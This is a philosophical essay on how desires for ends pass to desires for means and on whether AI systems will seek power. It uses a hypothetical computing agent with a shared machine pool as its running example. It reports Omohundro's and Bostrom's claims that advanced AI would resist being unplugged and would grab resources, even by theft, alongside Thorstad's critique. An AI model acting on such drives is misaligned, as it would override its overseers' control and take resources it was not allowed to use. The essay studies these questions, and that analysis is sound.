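# Instrumental desires, limited inference and the argument that AI systems will seek power

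## Why does it matter which means an agent notices?

An instrumental desire is a desire for something because the agent believes it will help bring about something else the agent wants. For example, a traveller usually wants a train ticket for the sake of the journey. A final desire, which some philosophers call "ultimate" or "intrinsic", is a desire for something for its own sake. Philosophers of action have long asked how wanting an end leads an agent to want the means. The question now also matters in the study of risks from artificial intelligence, where several writers argue that capable AI systems with very different final goals will all tend to pursue power, resources and survival because these are such useful means. They call this instrumental convergence. But no agent, human or artificial, notices every means that would be useful to it.

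Suppose an AI agent runs computing jobs for a research group, and one evening an operator asks it to finish a long calculation by morning. At its present speed, the job will end around noon. The agent knows from the program's notes that the calculation would go faster on more machines, and from its list of permissions that it can take machines from a pool the group shares. But it hasn't put these two facts together, so it runs the job all night on the machines it started with and misses the deadline. Did it want the machines in the pool?

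It is unclear whether the agent wanted the particular machines in the pool. Perhaps it did, since it wanted the calculation done, had every fact it needed, and would have agreed at once that the pool might help if the operator had asked at midnight. But the agent never considered those machines as a help with anything and did nothing to get them, which is about as good a reason to say it didn't want them. It may well have wanted more machines in general, as a person short of money wants money without wanting the contents of any particular till.

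Desires typically show up in action, feeling and thought. Someone who desires tea tends to make some, enjoys the prospect of it and keeps thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential, though rival theories start from pleasure or from seeing something as good. The worry about AI systems is about what they will do, so the link between desire and action is what matters here, whatever else a full theory of instrumental desire has to include. "Want" can be used of software in that sense, though it may seem a strong word.

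What the overnight agent lacks is a means-end belief, a belief that one thing would help bring about another. Philosophers understand "means" broadly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a means can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room, but it can also form part of the end, satisfy a precondition for it or head off something that would prevent it, and it need not be certain to work. Taking machines from the pool is an ordinary causal means. The agent could reach the belief in one step:

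1. More machines would speed up the calculation.
2. Taking machines from the pool would give the agent more machines.
3. So taking machines from the pool would speed up the calculation.

It believes 1 and 2 and has not arrived at 3.

Transmission is the passing of desire from an end to a means. Philosophers also use the word for reasons: if there is reason to pursue an end, they say, there is reason to take the means. Desires and reasons aren't always transmitted together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, though she understandably wants to. The overnight agent is in the opposite position. On the same view, it has a reason to take the machines, but it doesn't yet want to because none of its beliefs connect them to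 the calculation.

An agent has limited inference when it has not drawn all the conclusions that follow from what it believes. This is different from ignorance. The overnight agent already knows about the pool, so it could come to want the machines in it just by thinking, whereas an agent that had never heard of the pool would first have to learn something new.

### Logical omniscience

The standard formal models of belief imply that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs taken together. This would also be the simplest view to hold.

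Logicians represent an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be. The set contains every world that is compatible with what the agent believes, and the agent believes a proposition when that proposition is true in all of them. Now let the agent believe *p*, and let it also believe that if *p* then *q*. Both are true in every world in the set. But in any world where both are true, *q* is true as well. So *q* is true throughout the set, and by the definition the agent believes *q*. With B for "the agent believes that", the principle is

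B(*p* → *q*) → (B*p* → B*q*).

In every model of this type, whatever else the modeller decides about belief, an agent believes every consequence of anything it believes. It also believes every theorem of its logic, since logical truths are true in all possible worlds. This is called logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* presents it as the main complaint against the whole approach.

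The overnight agent cannot exist in a model of this kind. Statement 3 is true in every world where statements 1 and 2 are true, so an agent believes 3 as soon as it believes 1 and 2.

Actual agents go through such stages all the time. Inference takes time and memory, and even a handful of premises has infinitely many consequences, nearly all of them useless. The factors of a three-hundred-digit number follow from its digits and the rules of multiplication, but nobody blames an agent for not seeing them at a glance. The overnight case is more awkward because the missing step is so short that failing to take it looks like a lapse. But people often have lapses like this, such as walking past the post office with a letter they meant to send still in their pocket, even though they know what post offices are for.

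Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish logician whose 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* did much to found the subject, granted from the start that a person who knows that *p* "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the statements are complicated. He first reinterpreted the formalism as describing what is implicit in a person's knowledge. On this reading, somebody who denies a remote consequence of what they know is not irrational, although Hintikka called the denial "indefensible". Critics replied that the fault lies in the thinker's limits rather than in the proposition. In the 1970s Hintikka and others changed the models to include "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to spot. The overnight agent fits such a model. It has not ruled out a world where the pool would supply more machines and more machines would speed the work, yet the machines from the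 pool would not.

Hintikka's first response is still useful for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent had the information, for example, only needs to know what the agent's beliefs contain. But that isn't enough to predict what the agent will do between midnight and six, and the argument that AI systems will seek power is a prediction about what agents will do.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

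The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

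Omohundro's stock example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot built to win as many chess games as it can against good players. An unplugged robot wins none, so it will form the subgoal of stopping people from unplugging it. It will also try to get computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, it may break into computers and rob banks. The argument is supposed to apply to nearly every other goal, because nearly all of them are easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter.

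A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), reduces the case for self-protection to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none once somebody has turned you off, then you should try to stay on. This has the same form as the inference about the pool. Omohundro adds that his nine-year-old nephew can follow the argument and explain it to his friends. But following an argument that someone else has laid out is easier than thinking of it unprompted, and the drives are supposed to appear in systems without anybody's prompting.

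Omohundro recognized the need for reasoning. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 conference talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a system would foresee its own later self-modifications, provided it could work out, at least to some degree, what its actions would lead to. He also expected gaps in reasoning to close, because a self-improving system would look for its own irrationalities and remove them where that didn't take too many resources, coming closer and closer to the ideal agent of economic theory.

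The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it the formulation that most later writers quote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wanted to predict what an AI system would do when nobody knows its final goals. He thought this was pressing because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi for ever. His thesis is that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that" these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug, and points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return,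 even though filing one serves most people's goals.

By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He acknowledges that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental values that bear on its situation, so he writes mostly about a hypothetical superintelligence, which would far outdo any human at such reasoning. He allows that even a superintelligent agent might fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domains. The overnight agent is much less capable than a superintelligence, as is any agent that can miss a one-step inference about its own job.

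### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's sentence changes its subject at the word "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad takes it apart at that point. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in it:

- *Goal realization*: there are several values that would make an agent's final goal likelier to come about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
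- *Goal pursuit*: there are several values that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.

Goal realization concerns which things would help agents achieve their goals. It could be true of money or computing power even if no agent had ever thought about either. Whether agents act to get these things is a matter of goal pursuit. Thorstad finds that many later authors define instrumental convergence as goal realization alone, then assume or argue that goal pursuit follows.

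On the night of the calculation, taking machines from the pool would have helped the agent meet its deadline, but the agent didn't try to take them. One case proves nothing about agents in general, and Bostrom wrote only about what is likely. But this one does show that a thing's usefulness isn't enough to make an agent pursue it, and that the agent must normally at least notice the use. An agent might learn to collect machines without knowing what they are for, for example because training had rewarded it for doing so. That would be pursuit of a sort, but the argument from usefulness would not explain it.

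Thorstad raises a different objection, that agents have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his own ends, he writes, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He mentions doubts about whether AI systems are well described as having goals and optimizing for them, but sets these aside. His main target is the stronger claim of *catastrophic goal pursuit*, that many agents would pursue instrumental values to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that neither the informal case for this claim nor the power-seeking theorems, which are mathematical results about which choices are best under most goals, establishes it.

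Competing goals and limited inference can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a second agent in the research group has worked out that the pool would help, but leaves it alone because other people's jobs are running there. Neither this agent nor the overnight agent touches the pool, so someone who looked only at the logs could not tell them apart. It is natural to say that the second agent wants the machines to some degree. Its desire is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of taking them but can be outweighed by other desires. It is unclear whether the overnight agent has any desire for the machines at all.

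The two agents would also respond differently to more thought. Another hour of reasoning would give the considerate agent no new motive to raid the pool, unless it discovered that the other jobs matter less than it had thought. The overnight agent could easily reach statement 3 in that hour. Whether it then took the machines would depend on what else it cared about, which nobody has yet had a chance to find out. If AI systems leave power and resources alone because they care about other things, they may well continue to do so as they become more capable. But if they do so because they haven't noticed that power and resources would be useful, Bostrom's remark about intelligence gives a reason to expect them to stop.

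Two questions arise about a model that has a goal and knows enough to infer that power or resources would serve that goal, but has never made the inference. The first is what the model wants before it makes the inference, including whether it already desires power or resources. The second is what happens once it makes the inference.

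## What is it to want something as a means?

Before a model has inferred that power would serve its goal, what it wants depends partly on what an instrumental desire is. In David Hume's example, a man who is asked why he exercises says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants that, he says sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. His desire to exercise depends on other desires and on a belief about what exercise does. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also a state of mind separate from those desires and that belief.

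Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, defines instrumental desires as those that an agent's other desires and means-end beliefs rationally explain. This definition leaves open whether those desires and beliefs cause the instrumental desire or whether it consists of them.

On the reductive view, an instrumental desire is, in the philosopher Michael Smith's words, "nothing over and above" the final desire and the means-end belief that explain it. Smith, the view's most prominent defender, set it out in the first half of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004). Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, take final desires to be real states of the brain, which affect attention and learning as well as action, but they regard instrumental desires as "mere manifestations" of final desires and beliefs. Sinhababu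 (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argues that action needs no mental state beyond a desire and a suitable means-end belief. Unlike Smith, he later concluded that the combinations people call instrumental desires shouldn't count as desires. David Chan also finds the notion redundant, and thinks that people intend means rather than desire them.

*Theorizing about desire*, a 2008 blog post, shows the appeal of the view with an example. Someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Perhaps they only want a pleasant taste and wrongly believe that eating this object would provide one, and have no separate desire to eat it. That is enough to explain why they reach for the apple. The post adds that it probably also explains, better than a separate desire would, why the person will stop once they learn the apple is plastic.

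### Smith's proviso

Smith adds that the final desire and the means-end belief must stand "in a suitable relation". Gregory (2025), in *Structural Rationality in Desire*, explains why Smith needs this condition. Suppose you want to sell more widgets, and you learn something that, together with what you already know, implies that a new website layout would increase sales. You may immediately want to change the layout. But if the chain of inference is long, or you are tired or thinking about something else, you may not.

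Your reasoning from a wish for more sales to a desire for a new layout can fail in two ways. First, you may never conclude that a new layout would increase sales. The overnight agent with the shared pool was in this position. It had no means-end belief, so it had no instrumental desire on the reductive view, and Smith needs no extra condition to say so. Second, you may draw the conclusion but fail to connect it with your wish for more sales.

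Suppose that on the following night another user asks the agent what the pool is for. It replies, correctly, that taking machines from the pool would speed up long calculations, including the one now running. Then it goes back to its schedule, where the calculation is again due by morning, and doesn't think of the pool. Now it has both the end and the means-end belief. If having both were all there is to an instrumental desire, the agent would want the machines. With the proviso, Smith can say it doesn't, because the agent hasn't put the two together.

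But "come together" is a metaphor, and Smith explains nothing if he can say only that the desire and the belief are suitably related whenever the agent wants the means. His paper suggests that being rational may be what relates them. He treats instrumental rationality as coherence between an agent's final desires and its means-end beliefs, and he thinks it has no special connection with reasoning.

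### The argument from necessitation

Cox examines an argument that uses rationality in this way, and which philosophers widely take to be the best case for the reductive view. It concerns Jane, who wants to keep her health and believes that exercise would help. Its first premise is:

Necessarily, if Jane has this desire and this belief and is also fully rational, she wants to exercise.

This sounds right. Jane could want health and believe that exercise promotes it without feeling any pull towards exercise, but then she would be less than fully rational. We still need to explain why the desire for health, the belief and rationality together necessitate a desire to exercise. On the reductive view, the desire to exercise consists of those three conditions together. Alternatively, the three conditions might consist partly of the desire to exercise, or some further thing might underlie both.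 Nobody has a candidate for the further thing, and it is hard at first to see how a desire to exercise could be part of wanting health, believing that exercise promotes health and being rational, which leaves the reductive view.

Cox thinks the argument trades on two meanings of "fully rational".

In one sense, a person is fully rational if they meet every requirement of rationality. Wanting the means to one's ends is plausibly one of these requirements, although its exact form is disputed. The premise is then true, but the explanation of it is wrong. Given her desire and her belief, Jane meets all the requirements partly because she wants to exercise. Cox compares this to paying taxes. A person's full compliance with the law consists partly of paying their taxes, not the other way round.

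In the other sense, a person is fully rational if they have a tendency to meet the requirements and nothing blocks it. In this sense, the premise is false. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker compared being rational to the dryness of the powder in a bomb. A spark sets off an explosion in dry powder only because of the laws of nature. Likewise, Jane's tendency would ordinarily lead her to want to exercise, but it is possible for her to have the tendency, the desire for health and the belief without wanting to exercise. Adding to the premise that her tendency actually operates would not help, because its operating partly consists in Jane coming to want to exercise. The argument would then assume what it was meant to explain.

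Cox suspects that Smith's "suitable relation" is meant to bridge this gap. If the phrase means that everything is in place for the agent to form the desire, the agent may still not form it. If it means that the agent has formed the desire, the account is circular. This complaint seems fair, and it leaves the case of the second night unsettled. Smith can say that the agent doesn't yet want the machines, but he needs an independent account of what would have to change for the agent to want them.

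The same objection has come up in the debate about introspection. Suppose Jane believes that it is about to rain, and also believes that she believes it. Shoemaker held that the second belief is just the first belief together with enough rationality, intelligence and grasp of concepts. Cox thinks Jane must also take some interest in whether she believes it, since people don't form beliefs about attitudes they have no interest in. Most philosophers reject Shoemaker's view of introspection but accept Smith's view of instrumental desire, though the arguments for the two are much alike. Amy Kind raised the objection against Shoemaker in 2003, and Cox argues that specialists on introspection have generally taken it into account while people who write about desire have not.

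### Do instrumental desires disappear with their reasons?

Cox still defends the reductive view, but as an empirical hypothesis about how minds happen to work. He starts from the observation that a rational person who acquires an end and a belief about how to achieve it comes to want the means, and stops wanting the means on losing either the end or the belief. On a causal hypothesis, the end and the belief produce and sustain a further state, the desire for the means. Cox prefers the hypothesis that the end and the belief together already play the role of a desire for the means, so there is no further state to produce.

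He gives three reasons for preferring it. The weakest is that a mind that works this way needs fewer states and fewer links between them. He also argues that a separate instrumental desire would be redundant, because a rational person who wants health and believes exercise will bring it is already disposed to act just as if they wanted to exercise. He puts most weight on the third reason, which is how closely instrumental desires depend on the final desire and the belief behind them. Smith had said that an instrumental desire vanishes as soon as the agent loses either one, and had asked why it should if they were merely part of its causal history.

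Cox admits that Smith drew the conclusion too quickly. A desire might be separate from its causes and still last only as long as they do, just as a light stays on only while its switch is on. But causal links sometimes fail. If instrumental desires were separate states, Cox argues, we should expect to find "stray" ones that had outlived their causes, and nobody has observed any.

The first two reasons look weaker when inference is limited. A mind that stores no desires for means has to combine its ends and beliefs again each time it acts. That saves storage but takes more reasoning, which is scarce in such a mind. A separate desire for the means duplicates the disposition to act only while the agent is combining its end with its belief. On a busy evening, when the agent isn't combining them, a stored desire for the means could still lead it to act. The third reason depends on whether strays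 exist.

### The shopping list and CoffeeWorld

Gregory thinks an instrumental desire is a state of mind in its own right. A final desire and a belief normally cause it, but the agent can store and recall it without them.

Gregory's first argument uses a shopping list. You go to the shop with eggs, milk and honey in mind. You want the milk for something, but you may well have forgotten what. We memorize lists because having to recall every recipe to remember the milk would be a nuisance. Gregory says beliefs are similar. A creature that believed *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, could in principle work out *q* afresh whenever it mattered and never form the belief that *q*. For creatures like us, it makes more sense to store *q*.

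A defender of the reductive view can say that wanting pancakes and believing that pancakes need milk includes a disposition to think of milk when you are in a shop. You could then think of milk without thinking of pancakes, and without having a separate desire for milk. Gregory grants that this is possible but finds it ad hoc. A simpler reply is that you stored a belief that milk will serve some purpose of yours, and you want your purposes served, whatever they are. That would be an ordinary means-end belief with a vague end. So the shopping list example makes it plausible that we have separate desires for means, but doesn't establish that we do.

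The other argument is meant to be more decisive. Suppose you want pleasure and believe that a café called CoffeeWorld sells pleasant coffee, so you come to want to go there next week. Then a friend tells you that its coffee is awful. You believe the friend but don't connect the news with your plans. If asked, you would say that CoffeeWorld doesn't sell pleasant coffee, and also that you want to go there next week. If both questions had come up together, you might have noticed the mismatch and changed your mind. Until then, Gregory says, you have an instrumental desire without the belief it was based on.

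If he is right, the reductive view is false. Smith's proviso doesn't help, because it deals with agents who have the ingredients without the desire, and this agent still has the desire after losing one of the ingredients.

Gregory considers two replies. One is that the desire to visit CoffeeWorld has become a final desire. Desires do sometimes change in this way. Someone may take up ballet to impress a person they are in love with, and come to value it for its own sake. But a final desire would persist after a reminder of the original motive. The dancer wouldn't give up ballet, whereas you would very probably drop the idea of visiting CoffeeWorld as soon as someone reminded you that you only wanted to go for the coffee.

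The other reply is that only an intention remains. Intentions do tend to survive changes in the beliefs and desires behind them, which helps make them useful for planning and coordinating with others. This reply would suit Chan, who already wants to replace instrumental desires with intentions. Gregory answers that you arguably can't intend to do something you have no desire to do. He also changes the example so that CoffeeWorld is in a distant country you will never visit, and you only daydream about going. You learn that the local tourist board invented its reputation, but the daydream persists. You never intended to go, so what remains can't be an intention. The second answer is better, because a defender of the reductive view could reject the first by denying that intention requires desire.

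A third reply, which seems harder to dismiss, is that you may still have the old belief. Your beliefs may be fragmented, meaning that they are held in separate parts that guide you in different situations. When you think about coffee, you draw on what your friend said, but when you think about next week, you still draw on your old view that CoffeeWorld is a pleasant place to go. On this account the desire was always based on a belief you still held, and it disappears when you are reminded because the reminder brings the two parts together. Gregory's story is consistent with this, so the case doesn't refute the reductive view outright. But the reply replaces a stray desire with a stray belief, and if beliefs can persist in this way, it is harder to be confident that desires never do.

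Nobody in this exchange cites an experiment. Cox says that strays have not been observed, and CoffeeWorld is a realistic but invented case. Gregory argued in a 2021 book that desires are beliefs about what there is reason to do. Separate states fit naturally with that theory, but neither of his arguments here relies on it. Cox treats the reductive view as a contingent hypothesis, so he can accept that other creatures might be built differently. The reductive view could also be true of some desires and not others. Someone who flicks a switch to light a room may need only the end and the belief, while someone with a week of errands may store a dozen desires whose reasons they have forgotten.

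### From thirst to the vending machine

So far the question has been what an instrumental desire consists of. There is also the matter of how wanting one thing can move an agent to do another. The philosopher Thomas Nagel found it puzzling that thirst should be able to make someone put a coin in a slot. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, lists three ways it might happen:

1. The desire for the drink, together with the belief about the machine, moves the person directly.
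2. The desire and the belief produce a separate desire to put in the coin, and that desire moves the person.
3. The person already has a standing desire to take the means to their ends, whatever those turn out to be.

The reductive view fits naturally with direct motivation, and Gregory's view fits with a separate desire. A standing desire to take the means to one's ends doesn't help much by itself. The person must still connect it with the belief that putting this coin in this slot is such a means, so the original problem comes back.

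Finlay leaves the details of the mechanism to cognitive scientists and focuses on an objection to all three, which Nagel and Christine Korsgaard pressed. Korsgaard imagines a being that can reason about causes and identify the means to its ends, but isn't moved to take them. If people take the means only because human minds happen to be built that way, such a being is possible, and so is one that wants a drink and is moved to pour it away. Nagel and Korsgaard conclude that taking the means rationally must involve something other than desire, a capacity to respond to reasons. Smith notes in *Reason and Desire* that rationalists and their opponents agree that norms of rationality govern how people come to desire things, much as they govern belief. They disagree about whether desire can account for the motivation to take the means.

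Finlay answers that Korsgaard's being would not have the end in the first place. He holds, and thinks his opponents agree, that to desire something is to have some motivation towards it. If you want your children to be happy, that motivation can only be towards making them happy, since "my children's being happy" is not an action you can perform. And to believe that something is a means to their happiness is to believe that it is part of making them happy, or that it would help. So whoever wants the end already has motivation towards whatever they believe to be the means. This seems mysterious only if we describe the action oddly, for example by saying that a thirsty person at a drinks machine is pushing metal discs through a slot, when they would normally say that they are getting a drink.

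The motivation need not show in behaviour. Finlay describes a man, Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife and never acts on it. When a job abroad comes up, he briefly counts being far from her as a reason against it, then recoils from the thought. Finlay thinks wanting consists of this kind of mental activity. In its most primitive form, this activity is just looking for a means, so an agent can be motivated to find means before it has identified any.

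On Finlay's account, if the overnight agent looked for ways to finish sooner but missed the pool, it was motivated towards means, though not towards that one. If it never looked, and did nothing else to help the calculation along, it wasn't actively wanting the calculation done by morning, though it may still have had a standing desire for this.

The agent on the second night is a more awkward case for Finlay. It believed that taking machines from the pool would speed up the calculation. Taken strictly, Finlay's conclusion implies that if it wanted the calculation done sooner, it must have had some motivation to take them, but there was no sign of any. The agent never had the end and the means in view together, so its case is much more ordinary than that of Korsgaard's being, which has both in view and isn't moved. Finlay may be able to accommodate it. He says elsewhere in the paper that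 some process of thought must activate an agent's knowledge that an end is out of reach, and he could say the same about knowledge of means. But then an agent's desires would motivate it only towards the means it had brought to mind, which is the proviso Smith adds.

### Unconnected and leftover desires

The two main views agree that on the second night the agent doesn't want the machines in the pool. Smith's explanation is that its end and its belief are not suitably related, while Gregory's is that it has not formed the further state. On both views, an agent can have the end and the belief without having the desire. Whether a model that overlooks how power would be useful lacks a desire for it also depends on whether a readiness to act could count as a desire.

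The views differ about an agent that keeps a desire after losing the belief that satisfying it would help. Suppose the agent did infer that more machines would help with its calculation, and stored in memory the aim of getting them from the pool. A month later, the programmers rewrite the calculation so that it can run on only one machine. The agent reads the notice and, if asked, correctly says that extra machines would no longer help, but that evening it still requests twenty of them.

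On Gregory's view, the agent may still want the machines, and it will probably stop wanting them once it considers the notice and the request together. Smith would have to say that the instrumental desire ended when the agent took in the notice, and explain the request some other way, perhaps as a leftover intention or an old belief that survives in the part of the system that makes requests. Either way, the agent takes machines it has no use for. Someone who listed its final desires and means-end beliefs, and assumed that it always combined them, would wrongly expect it to take machines on the second night and to leave them alone a month later.

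## Which means must a rational agent want?

On the second night the agent ignored the machines in the pool, although it knew they would help. A month later it asked for twenty extra machines, although it knew they wouldn't help. Both look like mistakes, but the views about what an instrumental desire consists of don't explain what is wrong with them. Whether an agent that desires an end also comes to desire the means is a psychological question, separate from whether the agent has gone wrong if it doesn't.

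Finlay comes close to merging the two. He holds that nobody can want an end without feeling some motivation towards what they believe is the means to it, and he suggests that this necessity is why taking the means looks like a demand of reason. But anyone who thinks the second night could happen needs a rule that an agent can break.

An agent can go wrong by failing to respond to the reasons it has, or by having attitudes that clash with one another. Philosophers call the absence of such clashes structural rationality. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is the bad one, but they can agree that he shouldn't hold both. Likewise, we don't need to approve of an agent's goals or know anything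 about its situation to say that its desires don't fit its beliefs.

The simplest rule about means is:

Rationality requires that, if you desire E and believe that M is a means to E, you desire M.

If you want a beer and believe the pub sells it, you should want to go to the pub. Gregory defends a refined version of this rule. Most philosophers have written instead about intentions, where the usual rule covers only means that the agent believes are necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that flying would get them there. They can coherently have no intention of flying, because they may intend to go by sea. A rule about desires can cover both routes, since the desires are pro tanto. You can want to fly because it is quick and also want to sail because it is cheap, even though you can't take both routes at once.

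The rule as stated applies only when an agent lacks a desire it should have. By this rule, the agent is irrational on the second night, but a second rule is needed to show that the request for twenty machines is irrational.

### Dropping the end

Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt a grisly example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible, and thinks that this calls for a cleaver. Does rationality now require Jo to go after Jay with a cleaver? The case concerns intention, but the same puzzle arises for desire, and the solution depends on how much of the rule the word "requires" governs. Write R for "rationality requires that", D for "the agent desires" and B for "the agent believes". There are two readings:

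- Narrow scope: (D*E* ∧ B(*M* is a means to *E*)) → R(D*M*)
- Wide scope: R[(D*E* ∧ B(*M* is a means to *E*)) → D*M*]

On the narrow reading, if Jo wants to kill Jay and believes that a cleaver is the means, rationality requires Jo to want the cleaver. On the wide reading, it requires only that Jo not hold that desire and belief while being indifferent to the cleaver. Jo can comply by wanting the cleaver, no longer wanting to kill Jay, or no longer believing that a cleaver is the means. Gregory adopts the wide reading, on which having a foolish or wicked end does not mean that rationality requires foolish or wicked desires.

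The narrow reading may not follow from the wide one, even if we add that Jo has the end and the belief. Joseph Raz argued for a similar step about reasons. Suppose you have reason to take the means if you intend the end, and you do intend it. Then, he argued, you have reason to take the means. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, rejects this step and points out that similar reasoning about necessity is a fallacy. Necessarily, if Jane is a widow, she has been married. But it doesn't follow from Jane's being a widow that she had to marry, since she could have stayed single.

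On the wide reading, the overnight agent could make its attitudes coherent by no longer caring about the morning deadline. But if Bostrom is right that capable agents will tend to protect their final goals from change, few of them will give up a final goal. To be coherent, they must then either want the means or stop believing that it would help.

### Chainsaws and other clutter

Suppose you want your fingernails a little shorter and know that a chainsaw would shorten them. Under the simple rule, you must then want to cut them with a chainsaw, unless you give up the desire or the belief.

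The weakness of this desire isn't much of an objection, because people have plenty of weak desires. Gregory thinks the problem is that the rule requires a desire for every known means to every end, however outlandish the means and however minor the end. Rules about belief face the same problem. Gilbert Harman observed that any belief has endless trivial consequences. If you believe that it is raining, it follows that it is raining or Napoleon was a giraffe, and that it is raining or Napoleon was a teapot. It would be silly to call you irrational for not believing all of these.

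One way to narrow the rule is to limit it to desires that could affect what the agent later intends. Gregory thinks this excludes too much. In his example, Sarah wants to avoid needless pain, and some people tell her that they are about to drag her to a dentist to have a healthy tooth pulled. She can't stop them, so wanting them to leave her alone would make no difference to her plans. But something would be wrong with her if she didn't want them to.

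Gregory prefers to say that the rule applies only when the agent attends to the fact that the means would serve something it wants. Most people never think of a chainsaw as a way to cut their nails. Once you do, he says, there is some slight rational pressure to want one, and he doesn't find this hard to accept. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report similar proposals about belief. Some philosophers say that a person must recognize a consequence before they can be irrational for not believing it. Broome says the person must care whether it is true, and Kiesewetter says they must attend to it.

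The condition has to sit outside the requirement:

If the agent attends to the connection, then R[(D*E* ∧ B(*M* is a means to *E*)) → D*M*].

If the requirement treated attention as one more thing the agent mustn't combine with the others, the agent could comply by ceasing to pay attention, and it would be strange to count that as becoming more rational.

Gregory doesn't discuss AI systems, but his condition implies that an AI agent that never attends to a means breaks no rule by not wanting it. On the first night, the overnight agent had not concluded that taking machines from the pool would help, so even the simple rule did not require it to want them. On the second night it had that belief, so it would have broken the simple rule. It did not break the refined rule, because it never considered the machines as a way to meet its own deadline. It may still deserve criticism for not thinking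 harder about a deadline it was going to miss, but that criticism concerns how it used its time, and its desires and beliefs could still be rational.

The same goes for power. If an agent has never thought of power as useful for its goals, its lack of desire for power doesn't show that it is irrational, and knowing that it is perfectly coherent gives no reason to predict that it will want power. But this protects against power-seeking only until something draws the agent's attention to the connection, and an operator's passing question might be enough.

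### The lucrative career

A person wants to be happy and believes that money would help, so they come to want money. Then they notice a job that pays extremely well but would make them miserable. They are attending to the fact that the job is a means to money. Must they want the job?

Gregory says no, and restricts the rule again so that only final desires generate the requirement. The desire for happiness can require a desire for money, but the desire for money can't require a desire for whatever brings money. The desire for happiness would require a desire for the job only if the job served happiness, and it doesn't. This verdict assumes that we judge a means by its overall effect on the end. Someone who counted only the salary's contribution to the person's happiness might call the job a means to happiness and say that the desire for it should be easily outweighed.

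Philosophers found the same difficulty in principles about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny has reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. To do that he needs to bake a loaf, and one way to bake a loaf is to bake a giant one. But that would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake.

Another of Millsap's examples is worse. Suppose that a reason to pursue an end gives us reason to take any means that is necessary or sufficient for it, and that this rule can be applied repeatedly. Suppose also that there is reason to do E, and let F be anything.

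1. Doing E or F is necessary for doing E, so there is reason to do E or F.
2. Doing F is sufficient for doing E or F.
3. So there is reason to do F.

By this argument, a reason to finish a calculation is also a reason to paint the server room yellow. If only final reasons can be passed on, the argument stops after its first line, because painting the room doesn't help finish the calculation.

In *Ends to Means* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2017), Matthew Bedke avoids the problem by measuring every action directly against the agent's ultimate ends. He notes that Niko Kolodny's otherwise similar principle needs an extra clause to stop reasons from being passed on repeatedly.

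The restriction allows long plans. Buying a ticket may help you reach the airport gate, which may help you reach Alaska, and if you want to be in Alaska for its own sake, buying the ticket serves that desire too. Gregory also doesn't say that people should trace every desire back to its source. Someone shopping for lasagne ingredients starts from the desire to make lasagne, which is surely instrumental, and saves time by not asking why they want to make it. But a desire formed this way may serve only another instrumental desire, and Gregory argues that rationality then doesn't require it and may even forbid it.

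### Hunger and headaches

Broome's best-known counterexample was originally about reasons. Raz had proposed that an undefeated reason to do something gives us reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would facilitate it. Broome accepted that Raz didn't mean "each one", but showed what would go wrong if he did. Suppose you have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself. If you had reason to carry out each of these plans, you would have a reason to kill yourself. Broome thinks this is plainly false, and that preventing hunger doesn't count in favour of suicide even slightly.

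Ralph Wedgwood later endorsed the example. Gregory treats it as an objection to the rule about desire and gives several replies. Hardly anyone attends to death as a cure for hunger, so the rule seldom applies. If someone does attend to it, the desire the rule requires would be extremely weak beside their desire to live. They could also comply by replacing the wish to be rid of hunger with a wish to be full, which suicide wouldn't satisfy. And the wish to be rid of hunger is probably instrumental, in which case it generates no requirement.

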